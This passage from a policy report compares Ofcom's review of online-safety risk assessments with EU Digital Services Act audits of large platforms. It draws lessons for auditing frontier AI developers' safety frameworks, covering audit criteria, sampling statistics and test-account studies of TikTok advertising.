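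Some people who shaped the OSA agree with the critics. In the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *The Online Safety Act* (2026), the former minister Jeremy Wright said that the law allows more action than Ofcom is prepared to take. Lorna Woods, a law professor whose work influenced the OSA, observed that Ofcom had concentrated on age checks and on removing illegal content, both of which Parliament had specifically mentioned. Risk assessments are meant to find the problems that Parliament did not list, so they are weakened most if the regulator waits for explicit instructions.

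### The second year

Ofcom (2025) then issued a bulletin with more specific demands. It told providers to take account of the first year's faults and to name the individual responsible for each assessment. It also said it would check whether they assess risks before making significant changes, such as adding AI functions.

On 1 April 2026 Ofcom sent binding notices to 30 providers, covering 43 services and more than 70 assessments, with a deadline of 31 July. *Pressing platforms to prioritise safety by design* (Ofcom, 2026) describes the recipients as among the world's largest and riskiest sites and apps. Ofcom does not appear to have published its findings from these records yet. The findings will be the first real test of whether negotiation improved the evidence as well as the paperwork.

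Meanwhile, Ofcom has taken formal action over risk assessments in individual cases, mostly against smaller sites:

- It fined the message board 4chan £50,000 for failing to assess the risk of illegal content, as RPC's *Ofcom fines 4chan for breaches of Online Safety Act* reports.
- It found that a suicide forum had no suitable and sufficient assessment, relying partly on evidence from the Molly Rose Foundation, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.
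- In January 2026 it opened an investigation into X over Grok, which includes X's risk assessment duties, as Mondaq's *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms* sets out.

Ofcom's *Investigation into the provider of Im.ge and its compliance with duties* provisionally found that the provider had not carried out a proper risk assessment. Ofcom also proposed to decide part of the outcome itself under section 134 of the OSA, so that the provider's legal duties would apply as if it had rated its service high-risk for child sexual abuse images. If Ofcom used this power widely, companies would gain much less from rating their risk too low.

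Ofcom's fines have had less effect so far. *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from Ofcom's online safety director to the Lords committee, reported 31 fines against 11 providers for all kinds of breach, totalling more than £7 million. Only two providers had paid, and their combined £135,000 was about 2% of the total. Most of the services Ofcom has pursued are small and based abroad. Griffiths expects larger companies to be more likely to pay, and most of them have UK assets that Ofcom could pursue.

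There is also no sign yet that children are safer. *Online safety laws has so far not helped protect children in UK* (William, 2026) reported Ofcom's finding that the new measures had not "significantly" changed how many children suffer harm from social media. The finding describes the situation about nine months after the children's duties took effect in July 2025, before the July 2026 deadline. Wright told the Lords committee that harms multiply all the time, and that a lack of improvement is not necessarily a failure. This may be true, but a regulator could use the same argument to defend almost any lack of improvement.

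### Regulator review and paid audit compared

Ofcom has about 450 people working on online safety, according to Cheshire, and they can compare many companies' assessments. Ofcom could therefore see that no platform had rated its self-harm risk "high", while an auditor working for one platform might accept a "low" rating as a defensible judgement.

A private auditor, on the other hand, can use its right of access under the DSA to look more deeply into one company. Ofcom's yearly review starts from what the provider wrote, so Ofcom can tell when a company has not proved that its filter works, but not whether the filter works. To learn more, Ofcom has to demand further information or investigate. Cheshire gave the example of Grok and fake nude images, where Ofcom did not know what Grok had done until Ofcom investigated.

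Coverage differs just as much. The DSA's audits cover every very large service, while Ofcom, which regulates perhaps 100,000 providers, read 104 records in its first year and asked for fewer in its second.

Companies bear much of the cost whether an auditor or the regulator reviews them. Larger providers in the UK pay fees to Ofcom, which invoiced them for 2026/27, according to Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023*. Paying an auditor can give a platform more influence than paying Ofcom, because the platform can replace its auditor but not its regulator. Ofcom's budget still limits how much it can do. Cheshire told MPs that Ofcom needs more resources, and that two of its lawyers were in court that week against 50 from Meta, TikTok and X.

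The EU system is far more public than the British one, because its published assessments and opinions name the platform. Ofcom's review said that a major platform had rated itself low-risk for everything, but did not name it. The summaries that the largest services must now publish will help, but the companies write them, and they don't include Ofcom's judgement.

Ofcom has more leverage than an auditor, because a platform can refuse an auditor's recommendations. Ofcom persuaded Snap to revise its assessment, and in Im.ge's case it has proposed to set a rating itself. Direct review is therefore the better remedy for ratings that are too low, but only at the companies Ofcom chooses to examine. A yearly audit at least ensures that someone checks the other companies' assessments. A skilled person's report could combine a regulator's authority with an auditor's access, but section 104 reserves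 it for companies Ofcom is already concerned about.

### Three demands for a frontier developer

Ofcom can already demand risk assessments from some AI companies. According to Mondaq, the Online Safety Act (OSA) excludes a chatbot only if its users cannot interact with each other, it does not search several websites, and it cannot generate pornography. Where the OSA applies, the assessment covers content that people may encounter on the service, but not what the underlying model could do with its filters switched off, which a safety framework does assess.

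The demand for a named owner could apply unchanged to a frontier developer. For each model, the developer would state who wrote the risk report, who is responsible for it and who approved it. An auditor could then question the person who decided whether the test scores amounted to "substantial help". But this is also the easiest of the three demands to meet. The providers behind the 69 incomplete British records could have added the names quickly without improving any rating.

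Ofcom's demand for evidence behind each low rating needs rewording to apply to model developers, because the closest equivalent in most safety frameworks is a finding that a model is below a capability threshold. Developers have a similar incentive to rate risk low, so they should have to justify that finding at least as carefully as a finding that the model has crossed the threshold. Platforms can draw on years of user reports and removals, but a developer assessing a new model before release has to rely on tests. A poor score may mean only that the testers failed to bring out what the model can do, so the developer would also have to report how hard the testers tried to do so.

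Ofcom's wording on safeguards could stay almost as it is. The developer would list each safeguard, the risk it is meant to reduce, how it works, and how far it changed the conclusion about risk. An auditor could then see whether a decision to release a model depended on one filter or several. Proving that a filter works is harder for a developer than for a platform. A social network can count how many messages children receive from strangers before and after it changes a default setting. A developer may never learn that someone used its model to make a pathogen, so it depends on testers' attacks, which cover only the methods the testers tried.

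## Who sets the standard a company is judged by

Ofcom wrote its rating scale before it judged anyone's ratings, but auditors under the Digital Services Act (DSA) had no such scale. The DSA lists the duties they must audit, but words like "rapidly", "effective" and "reasonable certainty" leave unclear what a company must do to pass. An auditor therefore needs audit criteria, the concrete tests that decide whether a company has met a duty, and whoever writes them strongly influences the verdict.

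### From legal text to verdict

Article 28(2) of the DSA forbids platforms from showing advertising based on profiling to users they know "with reasonable certainty" to be minors. Profiling means using someone's personal data to predict things about them, such as their interests.

To audit this duty, someone first has to decide what counts as reasonable certainty. The criterion could be the age the user entered when signing up. A stricter one would also count signs of age the platform has picked up from the user's behaviour. The auditor then needs a materiality threshold, the amount of error it will tolerate. In Google's *Independent Audit on YouTube* (2024), the accounting firm EY generally treated an error rate above 5% as a failure.

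Suppose a 14-year-old signs up as a 19-year-old and spends her evenings watching revision videos for her school year. The platform shows her advertising based on profiling. It is complying if the criterion is the age she entered, but it may be breaking the law if her behaviour counts too. In that case, with enough users like her, the audit would end in a negative verdict.

Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond the Checkbox* that EY, when auditing Facebook, took "reasonable certainty" about a user's age to mean the age the user had entered, and reached a positive verdict. Meta showed no advertising to users it had identified as minors, so under that definition there was little it could fail on.

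Article 28(3) gives the definition some legal support, because it does not require platforms to process extra personal data to find out who is a minor. But it does not settle whether Meta may ignore what it already knows about a user, and EY's positive verdict depended on the answer.

The YouTube audit contains a simpler example. Article 12 requires a platform to let users communicate with it "directly and rapidly". Google defined rapid communication as communication where the required steps "do not hinder submitting the communication". EY went through the help pages from an EU internet address, tried each contact option and reached a positive verdict. The criterion covers how easily a user can send a message, so YouTube could have passed even if it took a month to reply. The wording of Article 12 allows that reading, but that reading requires the least from Google.

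### "Management's definition"

In *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, the lawyer Holznagel expected auditors to explain what each duty requires, much as a lawyer would. He found that the "audit criteria" in EY's Facebook audit mostly repeated the text of the DSA. Where Meta had defined a term the DSA leaves open, EY added Meta's definition to the criteria as "management's definition". EY's contract with Meta ruled out "opinions of legal interpretation", and EY's report made Meta responsible for defining ambiguous terms. Holznagel could not find one place where EY gave its own interpretation of the DSA or told Meta that a definition was inadequate.

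Some of Meta's definitions were at least precise. Facebook interpreted "without undue delay" in the rules on user complaints as within 72 hours. The DSA also requires platforms to suspend people who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content. Facebook set the threshold at seven infringements in a year, which led to a 24-hour block in the region concerned. Holznagel considers this surprisingly lenient. Facebook did not define "without undue delay" for its duty to handle reports from trusted flaggers (organisations with recognised expertise in illegal content).

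His main objection is legal. Article 37 requires the auditor to assess compliance with the DSA. If the auditor adopts the company's reading of the DSA, it assesses only whether the company did what the company thinks the law requires. A company could then pass by reading its duties narrowly.

Holznagel gives the example of Article 38, under which very large platforms must offer a feed that does not rely on profiling. Campaign groups had complained that Facebook and Instagram users who wanted this feed had to keep selecting it. EY did not mention the problem. Holznagel attributes this to the missing criterion, since EY had never worked out whether Article 38 requires the choice to be effective.

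Leaving definitions to companies also leads auditors to apply different tests to the same duty. Article 26(3) bans platforms from targeting advertising through profiling that uses sensitive data, such as health, sexual orientation or political opinions. Solarova and colleagues compared how auditors of four services checked compliance with this ban.

| Service | Auditor | What the auditor relied on | What this could miss |
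|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | EY | Advertisers choose from a list of targeting options that leaves out sensitive categories | Permitted options that pick out the same people |
| Facebook and Instagram | EY | A contract makes the advertiser responsible for the data it uses | Advertisers who break the contract |
| TikTok | KPMG | A system blocks advertisements containing forbidden keywords | Targeting by behaviour, which needs no forbidden word |

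On many duties, EY checked whether Meta complied with the regulation as Meta defined it. A reader who sees only the verdicts would assume that they measure the same thing, and Meta (2024) encouraged this assumption by announcing that over 90% of the audit's conclusions "show full compliance with the regulation".

The percentage also leaves out the duties on which EY reached no conclusion. In *Beyond Self-Reporting*, Zornetta (2026) counts 47 duties on which EY found Facebook compliant, five on which it found partial compliance, and 14 on which it gave no verdict because the European Commission was investigating. EY therefore found Facebook compliant on 90% of the duties it judged, but on only 71% of all the duties that applied.

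### The checkbox criticism and the auditors' reply

Critics call reviews like these checkbox audits. They say an auditor passes a company after confirming that a policy, setting or document exists and matches the company's description, without deciding whether the law requires more or whether the safeguard reduces any harm. This can happen even when everyone is honest and the auditor carries out every check with care.

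Solarova and colleagues trace the habit of relying on documents to financial auditing. Financial auditing methods suit ledgers and approval procedures, which tend to work the same way from month to month. A recommender system keeps changing as it learns from new data, so a document describing it is much weaker evidence of what it does.

Weak testing is part of the problem, but the criterion also limits how demanding a test can be. The DSA requires platforms that offer several versions of their recommender to let users switch between them. EY checked that Facebook's setting was available and easy to reach. KPMG applied a more demanding criterion to TikTok by trying to establish whether changing the setting had altered the recommendations throughout the audited period. KPMG could not get enough evidence, so TikTok looked worse than Facebook.

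Solarova and colleagues see a pattern in which auditors who admitted the limits of their work reached worse verdicts than auditors who made claims without supporting figures. They studied only four audit reports and three areas of the law, so the pattern may not hold more widely. But auditors do have an incentive to avoid strict criteria, because an auditor that sets a stricter criterion than other audit firms do makes its client look worse than the client's competitors.

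The auditors can reasonably reply that when they began, nobody had agreed on what compliance with most of the DSA looked like. Zornetta, who is critical of the first audits, accepts that the Commission's rules demanded a high level of assurance without supplying benchmarks or methods. The audit firm Forvis Mazars had told the Commission that companies and auditors would share an understanding of the criteria only by the second round, in 2025. CCIA Europe (2023), which represents technology companies, went further and asked for first-year audits to check only that controls exist, leaving their effectiveness to later years.

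Auditors can also point to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024). Before the audit starts, the company must give the auditor the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance. The auditor must then define the audit criteria "on the basis of" that information. If the company complies according to its own benchmarks but the auditor has remarks about them, the auditor should conclude "positive with comments".

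Deloitte told companies in its *Internet Regulation Updater* that many platforms and audit firms had asked for this, and that the final rules had dropped any suggestion that auditors might substitute their own criteria. It added that a company could discuss with its chosen auditor what kind of remark the auditor might make about the company's benchmarks, and when. That would let the company learn how its auditor is likely to react while it can still change its definitions. Such changes may improve the definitions, but they also make a critical remark less likely to reach the public.

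In the YouTube audit, EY also wrote in its defence that its professional standards prohibit auditors from developing their own criteria. But even by EY's account of the rules, an auditor can reject a company's inadequate criteria. EY said it could accept one of Google's definitions as reasonable, accept it and recommend an improvement, or reject it as insufficient. If it rejected a definition, it would either find that Google had not met the duty or conclude that it lacked the criteria to judge.

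Holznagel replies that the Commission's rules cannot change Article 37, which requires an assessment against the law itself, so they can only mean that auditors should use metrics compatible with the company's. The rule on "positive with comments" weakens his argument where a company's definition is merely debatable, because it lets the company pass the audit by its own benchmark. His argument is stronger for definitions that fall short of the law.

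The Commission's rules also call for auditors to use judgement. They refer to duties that need "contextual interpretations by the auditing organisation", and they require an auditor to analyse whether a company identified its risks appropriately and whether its safeguards are "reasonable, proportionate and effective". To do this, an auditor needs some view of what the law requires.

It is less clear that an accounting firm's view would be better than the company's. *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* argues that nobody can define terms such as "civic discourse" or "public security" without making choices about values. Voters chose neither the company nor an auditor such as EY to make those choices. Holznagel accepts that auditors would disagree, as lower courts do, and thinks this would help. If one auditor considers 72 hours too slow and another accepts it, the Commission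 can see the disagreement and settle it, but it may never consider the question if both copy the company's figure.

Auditors have not moved far in this direction. In the second-round audit reports that Google (2025) published for Google Play and that X (2025) published for its own service, each company was still responsible for interpretation and benchmarks.

### The auditor that rejected Pornhub's reasoning

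FTI Consulting, the firm that audits Pornhub, has shown that an auditor can reject a company's view of its duties. Article 28(1) of the DSA requires platforms to take "appropriate and proportionate measures" to keep minors safe. The Commission's rules suggest that the auditor first find out how minors use the service and what risks they face there. The auditor would then check whether the service has tools for establishing users' ages, whether these work, and how the company knows they work.

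Pornhub argued that checking ages across its whole site would do more harm than good. According to Scott and Jahangir, FTI rejected this argument in the 2026 audit and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. If FTI had let Pornhub decide what "proportionate" meant, the site could have passed without the checks.

By then FTI could refer to the Commission's guidelines on minors. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, an article by KPMG staff, suggested that companies could use the guidelines as benchmarks on a "comply or explain" basis and that auditors could challenge them, but it left open how far this would happen in the 2026 audits. The guidelines probably made FTI's position easier to defend, but they can't fully explain it, because they aren't binding and were only months old when Pornhub's previous audit came out with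 the same verdict.

Age checks are also unusually easy to judge, because a site either has them or it doesn't, and the Commission had made its own view public. An auditor who wanted to reject a platform's account of its effect on elections would have much less to rely on. Even a strict criterion does not by itself change what a company does. Pornhub kept its policy after the first negative verdict.

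Codes of conduct can supply further outside criteria. Codes on illegal hate speech and on disinformation became part of the DSA system in 2025. Compact reports that five of the seven very large platforms that signed the hate speech code included the results in their 2025 audits. Joining a code is voluntary, so a company can stay out if it dislikes a commitment.

### Safety frameworks as audit criteria

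Under the DSA, a legislature writes the duty and the company defines some of its terms. A frontier developer's safety framework favours the company more, because the developer writes the duty and defines all of its terms.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the non-profit SaferAI examined what twelve of these frameworks commit their developers to. They scored each framework against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a developer identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and who inside the company is responsible. For each of the 780 scores, they published the passage they relied on, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

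The scores were low, ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A developer that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, which means that much of the shortfall came from not adopting practices that at least one competitor already used.

SaferAI also had to choose a standard for these percentages, and it took one from earlier work led by Siméon Campos, who co-wrote the study. A developer could fairly object that nuclear power had decades to develop its practices. The study also graded written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it promises. The study's observations about wording matter more to an auditor than its scores, because anyone can check those observations against the frameworks.

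Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Thresholds often relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable definition. For major steps such as pausing development, most frameworks used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate", which a developer can't violate whatever it does. Facebook's 72 hours looks like a good criterion by comparison because, although it may be too generous, an auditor can check whether Facebook kept to it.

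Several developers also measured their risk relative to competitors. OpenAI, for example, reserved the right in its April 2025 framework to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. An auditor applying such a clause could find every company compliant even as safeguards weakened across the industry.

Few frameworks included checks on the developer's own decisions. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, a review by staff independent of the team being reviewed. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero.

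Anthropic's policy at that time provided for an outside review about once a year, but only of whether the company had followed the policy's main procedural commitments. The policy explicitly excluded substantive outcomes, so a reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had run its tests on schedule and that the right people had approved the results, but the review did not cover whether those results justified releasing the model. EY took a similar approach to Facebook. Its limits came from its contract and professional standards, whereas Anthropic wrote the limit into its own policy.

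Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026. The new version provides for outside experts to review the reasoning in Anthropic's risk reports in certain circumstances, which goes well beyond reviewing procedure. Anthropic also dropped its unconditional promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. An auditor using the new policy as the standard would have more to examine, but could no longer hold Anthropic to that promise.

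Stelling and colleagues found other commitments that had weakened between versions without a clear explanation. A company could improve its results by promising less, so an auditor should record which version applied when the company made its decision and what had changed since the previous version.

### What the EU, California and New York require

Laws now limit how freely developers can write their frameworks. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to an outside standard. Developers that sign it must submit a framework that meets specified criteria to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. They must define levels of risk in measurable terms and justify the level they will accept. They also agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they searched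 for a suitable evaluator and found none.

The developer still proposes the thresholds, but it has to defend them to a regulator that can disagree, which is more than EY asked of Meta. The outside testing is model evaluation rather than audit because the evaluators do not have to judge whether the developer followed its framework.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on the company's own text. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it sets thresholds, applies safeguards and uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. The law does not set the thresholds itself or require an independent audit. A developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change.

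Breaking the framework can cost a developer up to $1 million per violation. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what would count as a violation, and vague wording makes this harder to establish. The penalty therefore gives developers a reason both to keep their promises and to make fewer precise ones.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature first passed would have banned a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The law would then have set the standard, although courts and auditors would have had to decide what "unreasonable" meant. Amendments agreed with the governor removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. It now requires large developers to publish and follow their own frameworks, and creates an office in the state's financial regulator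 to oversee them. It does not require a yearly independent audit.

### When a self-written standard is worth auditing

The platform audits suggest that reviewing a company against its own standard is a useful first step if the standard is precise enough for the company to fail it. Until the audit report disclosed Meta's figure of seven infringements a year, nobody outside the company could have argued about it. The audit didn't correct the definition, but the Commission, a court or a campaign group can now say that it is too lenient.

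A frontier developer can also let outsiders check and dispute its standard. In the pathogen example, it could write down before testing that "substantial help" means novices complete at least 50% more steps with the model than with a search engine. If novices average ten steps with the search engine and sixteen with the model, the model has crossed the threshold of fifteen. An auditor can check this, and a biologist can argue that the threshold should have been twelve. The audit is worth very little if the developer chooses the figure after seeing the results, because it can then set the threshold at seventeen and the model will fall below it.

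A standard can be precise and still be far too weak. A developer that sets its limit at thirty steps would pass honestly, and could announce "full compliance" as Meta did. The auditor should print the company's definition next to the verdict and explain why it accepted that definition. It must also be free to reject a definition, as FTI rejected Pornhub's view of what was proportionate. An auditor that is not allowed to question the threshold can still catch a company breaking its commitments, but a positive verdict from that auditor is not evidence that the model is safe.

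## What auditors tested on the platforms

A precise criterion helps only if the auditor gathers evidence that could show the company failing it. Under the European Commission's audit rules, auditors can use almost any information as evidence, including documents, data from IT systems, interviews and tests, and they decide how much of each to use. In the first round of audits, in 2024, the large accounting firms relied heavily on documents and reported little testing of how the platforms behave.

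### Four kinds of evidence

Article 16 of the DSA requires a platform to confirm, without undue delay, that it has received a user's report of illegal content. An auditor could check this duty in four ways:

- Inspect documents. The auditor reads the procedure, and perhaps the code, for sending receipts. This shows how the company designed the system, but not whether receipts actually go out.
- Interview staff. An engineer may mention a problem that nobody wrote down, such as receipts failing at busy times. The auditor learns only what staff know and are willing to say.
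- Sample past cases. The auditor draws old reports from the company's database and checks whether each one got a receipt. This shows how often the system worked during the year, but only for reports that reached the database.
- Test the live system. The auditor files new reports from different countries, devices and languages. This can uncover a form that never submits, which would leave no trace in the database, but it covers only the days and conditions of the test.

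### Single submissions and matching descriptions

EY wrote that it had inspected "a submission" through Facebook's reporting tool and confirmed that the tool automatically sent a receipt. Holznagel objects that readers cannot tell whether EY tried different interfaces, inputs or dummy accounts. He contrasts this with testing under the NetzDG, an earlier German law on illegal online content, in which testers sent platforms a substantial number of reports and watched what happened.

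One trial may be enough to test an automatic receipt, since the software should do the same thing every time. It is much weaker evidence about a recommender, which treats each user differently. EY inspected the documentation and code for YouTube's recommender and found that the main parameters matched those on Google's public Transparency Center. This match doesn't establish that users see what the descriptions would lead them to expect.

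Solarova and colleagues cite a test in which researchers set up TikTok accounts that had never posted a comment. For 34% of the videos these accounts received, TikTok gave the explanation "You commented on similar videos". An auditor comparing TikTok's documents with its public statements could easily have missed that the explanation was false.

EY did go further on one point, comparing YouTube's recommendations before and after changing a user's settings. It reported that the settings had an influence, but not how much. It also wrote that it had validated "with reasonable accuracy" that YouTube distinguishes minors from adults, again without giving a figure.

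In its YouTube report, EY also said it did not give an opinion or "any form of assurance" on the design, operation and monitoring of the algorithmic systems. KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn contain similar statements. EY explained that algorithms may not consistently work as intended and may carry their programmers' biases. Holznagel calls EY's statement a white flag and argues that such suspicions are a reason to investigate.

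The disclaimer is a little narrower than he suggests, because EY also wrote that it had examined the algorithms as far as it needed to gather evidence of compliance. EY still gave verdicts on duties that concern recommenders, but a "positive" verdict is hard to interpret when the auditor will not vouch for how the recommender works.

### When auditors have to test an algorithm

The Commission's rules allow this approach. For every duty, Article 10(5) requires the auditor to test the company's internal controls, which are its own checks on whether it complies, and to analyse the evidence, including evidence about algorithms. But the auditor has to test compliance directly, for instance by testing an algorithm, only where it has "reasonable doubts" about the information it has seen or considers a test necessary.

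If a platform runs a weekly internal check that its non-personalised feed ignores what users have watched, the auditor has to test whether that check is reliable. The auditor does not have to open an account and look at the feed unless it has reason for doubt.

Under the rules, doubts can come from the auditor's own scepticism, from events such as a crisis during the audit, or from outside indications. The main examples of outside indications are Commission guidance and reports by the European Board for Digital Services. Holznagel asks how any auditor could lack doubts about recommender systems after years of research, journalism and whistleblowing. He thinks an official investigation should also count as an outside indication, but several auditors gave no verdict on duties under investigation. He adds that the rule only sets a minimum, so auditors were free to run tests even when they had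 no doubts.

He is right about the minimum. Auditors had a better excuse on the outside indications in 2024 than they have now, because the Board's first report, which names recommender systems among the recurring risks, came out more than a year after the first audits.

The larger problem is that the auditor decides whether it has doubts. An auditor that tests little will find few reasons for doubt, and admitting any doubt commits it to more work. The recitals are stricter and call for audits of algorithms to include tests, such as testing in simulated environments, collecting data from the live service, or trying to defeat a safeguard. But recitals only explain the rules and do not create duties of their own.

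### FTI's readability tests on X

FTI Consulting, which audited X in the first round, tested more and disclosed more of its method. Article 14 of the DSA requires terms and conditions to be in "clear, plain, intelligible" language. In X's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024), FTI ran the 2,745 words of X's terms for EU users through eight readability measures and listed its targets beside the results.

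| Measure | X's terms | FTI's target | Target met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Readability Index | 16.8 | Below 10 | No |
| Flesch-Kincaid Grade Level | 13.7 | Below 10 | No |
| FORCAST Grade Level | 11.1 | Below 10 | No |
| Gunning Fog Index | 16.2 | Below 10 | No |
| Flesch Reading Ease | 38.6 | Above 60 | No |
| Linsear Write | 63.1 | 70 to 90 | No |
| Dale-Chall Score | 6.1 | Below 8 | Yes |
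| CEFR level | C2 | "Higher than B3" | Unclear |

The first four measures estimate the years of schooling a reader needs. Flesch-Kincaid, for example, multiplies the average number of words per sentence by 0.39 and the average number of syllables per word by 11.8, adds the two and subtracts 15.59. A text with 20 words per sentence and 1.82 syllables per word scores about 13.7, which is university level. The B3 target is a mistake, because the CEFR, a European scale of language ability, runs from A1 to C2 and has no B3.

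FTI concluded that the terms were "not sufficiently readable for a material number of users", but still rated X "positive with comments". Elsewhere in the report, it considered the same terms comprehensible to a 12- or 13-year-old, apparently based on the Dale-Chall score. These conclusions conflict, which readers can see because FTI published the numbers, whereas nobody can check EY's "reasonable accuracy". The formulas are also limited, since a text with short words and sentences can still leave users unsure of their rights.

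FTI's simplest tests were among its most useful. It found that users in Germany and France had to click "contact us" twice to reach the right page. X had stated that its tool for reporting illegal content was accessible only within the EU, but FTI found that it worked worldwide. This showed that X had described its own service incorrectly, though the wider access did not break the law.

Other parts of the audit were thin. FTI looked at three user queries before declaring a "high level of assurance" that users could contact X directly and rapidly. It also rated X's compliance with its duty to keep a searchable public repository of advertisements "positive with comments". The European Commission (2026) later found that the repository was not available through a reliable tool, and responded to X's argument about what the audit had concluded.

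### How many cases are enough

An auditor who wants to know how often a platform makes a particular mistake can estimate the rate from a random sample. For a margin of error *e* at 95% confidence, the usual formula for the sample size *n* is:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ e²

Here *p* is the rate the auditor expects, and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. If the auditor repeated the exercise many times, about 95 in 100 of the resulting ranges would contain the true rate.

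A rate near 50% needs the largest sample for a given margin. To estimate it to within 5 percentage points, the auditor needs 3.84 × 0.25 ÷ 0.0025, or about 385 cases. To get within 1 point, it needs 9,604. A margin five times narrower takes 25 times as many cases. The platform's size hardly matters as long as the sample is random and the platform has far more cases than the auditor draws.

The first audits often used much smaller samples. *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger et al., 2025) compared the first reports on 19 services. EY typically checked 25 cases if there were more than 250, and otherwise 10% of them, with a minimum of five. If one of the 25 was wrong, it checked at least 15 more. KPMG took larger samples for riskier controls but published less detail. Deloitte mentioned mathematical models for choosing sample sizes but didn't name them. In its audit of Zalando, it tested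 16 notices against a 30-day benchmark for replies.

Auditors often use samples of 25 to check financial controls, where they have other evidence to rely on, but a sample that small shows little on its own. If the true error rate were 5%, the most that EY generally tolerated in its YouTube audit, a random sample of 25 would still contain no errors 28% of the time. An auditor would need 59 cases without an error to be 95% confident that the rate was below 5%.

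Rare harms are much harder to measure. Suppose one post in 1,000 contains an illegal threat. A random sample of 385 posts has a 68% chance of containing none, and a 5-point margin of error is fifty times the actual rate. To estimate the rate to within a tenth of its value, between 0.09% and 0.11%, the auditor would need about 384,000 posts. If two people each spent a minute on every post, the work would take them about 12,800 hours in total.

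Sekwenz and colleagues consider Snapchat's risk assessment the best practice among those they read, because Snapchat takes random samples every day and states a margin of error of 5% at 95% confidence. If that means 5 percentage points, the margin is fine for measuring something common but too wide to be much use for a harm found in one post in 1,000.

Auditors can reduce the work by dividing posts into groups, called strata, and sampling each one separately. They could sample more heavily from posts that users have reported, which are more likely to contain threats, and then weight the results to represent the whole platform. Strata can also add work if the auditor needs a precise result for each one. For a margin of error of 5 percentage points in each of the EU's 24 official languages, an auditor needs 385 posts per language, or 9,240 in total.

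### Deciding whether a post is illegal

The arithmetic works only if someone can determine which posts are illegal. Sekwenz and colleagues propose doing this through legal content analysis, which turns legal judgements into data an auditor can count. The auditor writes a codebook for each risk, listing the relevant provisions and how to apply them. At least two people then classify every post independently, and a team of experts settles their disagreements.

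The auditor also measures how far the two coders agree beyond chance. Cohen's kappa, one of the measures the paper suggests, is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two lawyers each classify 10% of the posts as illegal and agree on 90% of all the posts. They would agree on 82% by chance alone, so kappa is 0.08 ÷ 0.18, or 0.44. Because chance could account for most of their agreement, the auditor should probably improve the codebook before counting anything.

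Coders also need context. For example, a reply that reads "yes, let's do that" looks harmless until the coder sees the antisemitic post above it.

The choice of posts affects what an audit can find. A sample taken before moderation shows what users try to publish, while one taken afterwards shows what other users can see. An auditor who samples only public posts will not find lawful speech that the platform wrongly deleted. An auditor examining election risks has to collect posts during the campaign.

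Sekwenz and colleagues have not tried the full method on a platform, and the obvious objection is its cost. It would still give an auditor an error rate with a stated margin, which most of the first reports lacked.

### Test accounts on TikTok

Even a perfect sample of posts does not show which posts a recommender selects for a particular user. Researchers study this with fake accounts, often called sock puppets, which they can automate to behave like a certain kind of user.

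*Beyond the Checkbox*, by Solarova and colleagues, proposed this method for DSA audits and sketched a 20-day test of advertising to minors, but did not run it. A partly overlapping team ran a similar test on TikTok in December 2025. Their paper, *The DSA's Blind Spot* (Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues, 2026), examined whether TikTok was obeying the ban on showing minors advertising based on profiling.

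The team created accounts in pairs, with one user registered as 16 or 17 and the other as 20 or 21. Both had the same gender, apparent location in Germany and interest (beauty, fitness, gaming or politics), and ran at the same time, so that age was the main difference between them.

On the first day, each account searched for its topic, watched matching videos to the end, liked them and bookmarked them. A language model judged which videos matched. For the next ten days, each account spent an hour a day on TikTok's main feed, engaging with videos on its topic and skipping the rest.

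Another AI model looked at three frames of every video and sorted it into one of four categories:

- formal advertisements, which TikTok is paid to show;
- promotions that the creator has labelled;
- promotions without a label;
- ordinary videos.

Two researchers checked 113 of these classifications and agreed with about 90%. They dropped the pair of politics accounts because the model classified their videos poorly. Many of those videos were AI-generated satire or about Pakistani politics. The other six accounts were shown 7,095 videos, of which 1,346 were advertisements or promotions.

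The main measurement was the "profiling effect", which is the share of an account's advertisements that match its interest, minus the share on the same topic among accounts of the same age with other interests. The table gives the results for the minors' promotions, both labelled and unlabelled. Nearly all of these promotions were unlabelled.

| Minor's interest | Promotions on that topic | Same topic, shown to the other minors | Profiling effect |
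|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty | 136 of 148 (92%) | 5 of 89 (6%) | 86 points |
| Fitness | 40 of 45 (89%) | 10 of 192 (5%) | 84 points |
| Gaming | 41 of 44 (93%) | 0 of 193 (0%) | 93 points |

For formal advertisements, the effect among adults was only 10 to 16 points. The three minors saw 28 formal advertisements in total, compared with 515 for the adults, and the researchers found no consistent profiling. They concluded that TikTok complies with the ban, but that the ban does not cover most of the advertising minors see. Under the DSA, something is an advertisement only if the platform is paid to promote it, so an influencer's deal with a cosmetics brand falls outside the ban.

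The finding about the law is convincing. The finding that TikTok complies is weaker because it rests on only 28 advertisements. Three of the seven shown to the gaming minor were about gaming, an effect of 33 points that passed the study's own test of statistical significance. The researchers reasonably consider seven advertisements too few to support a conclusion, but a sample that small also can't rule out profiling.

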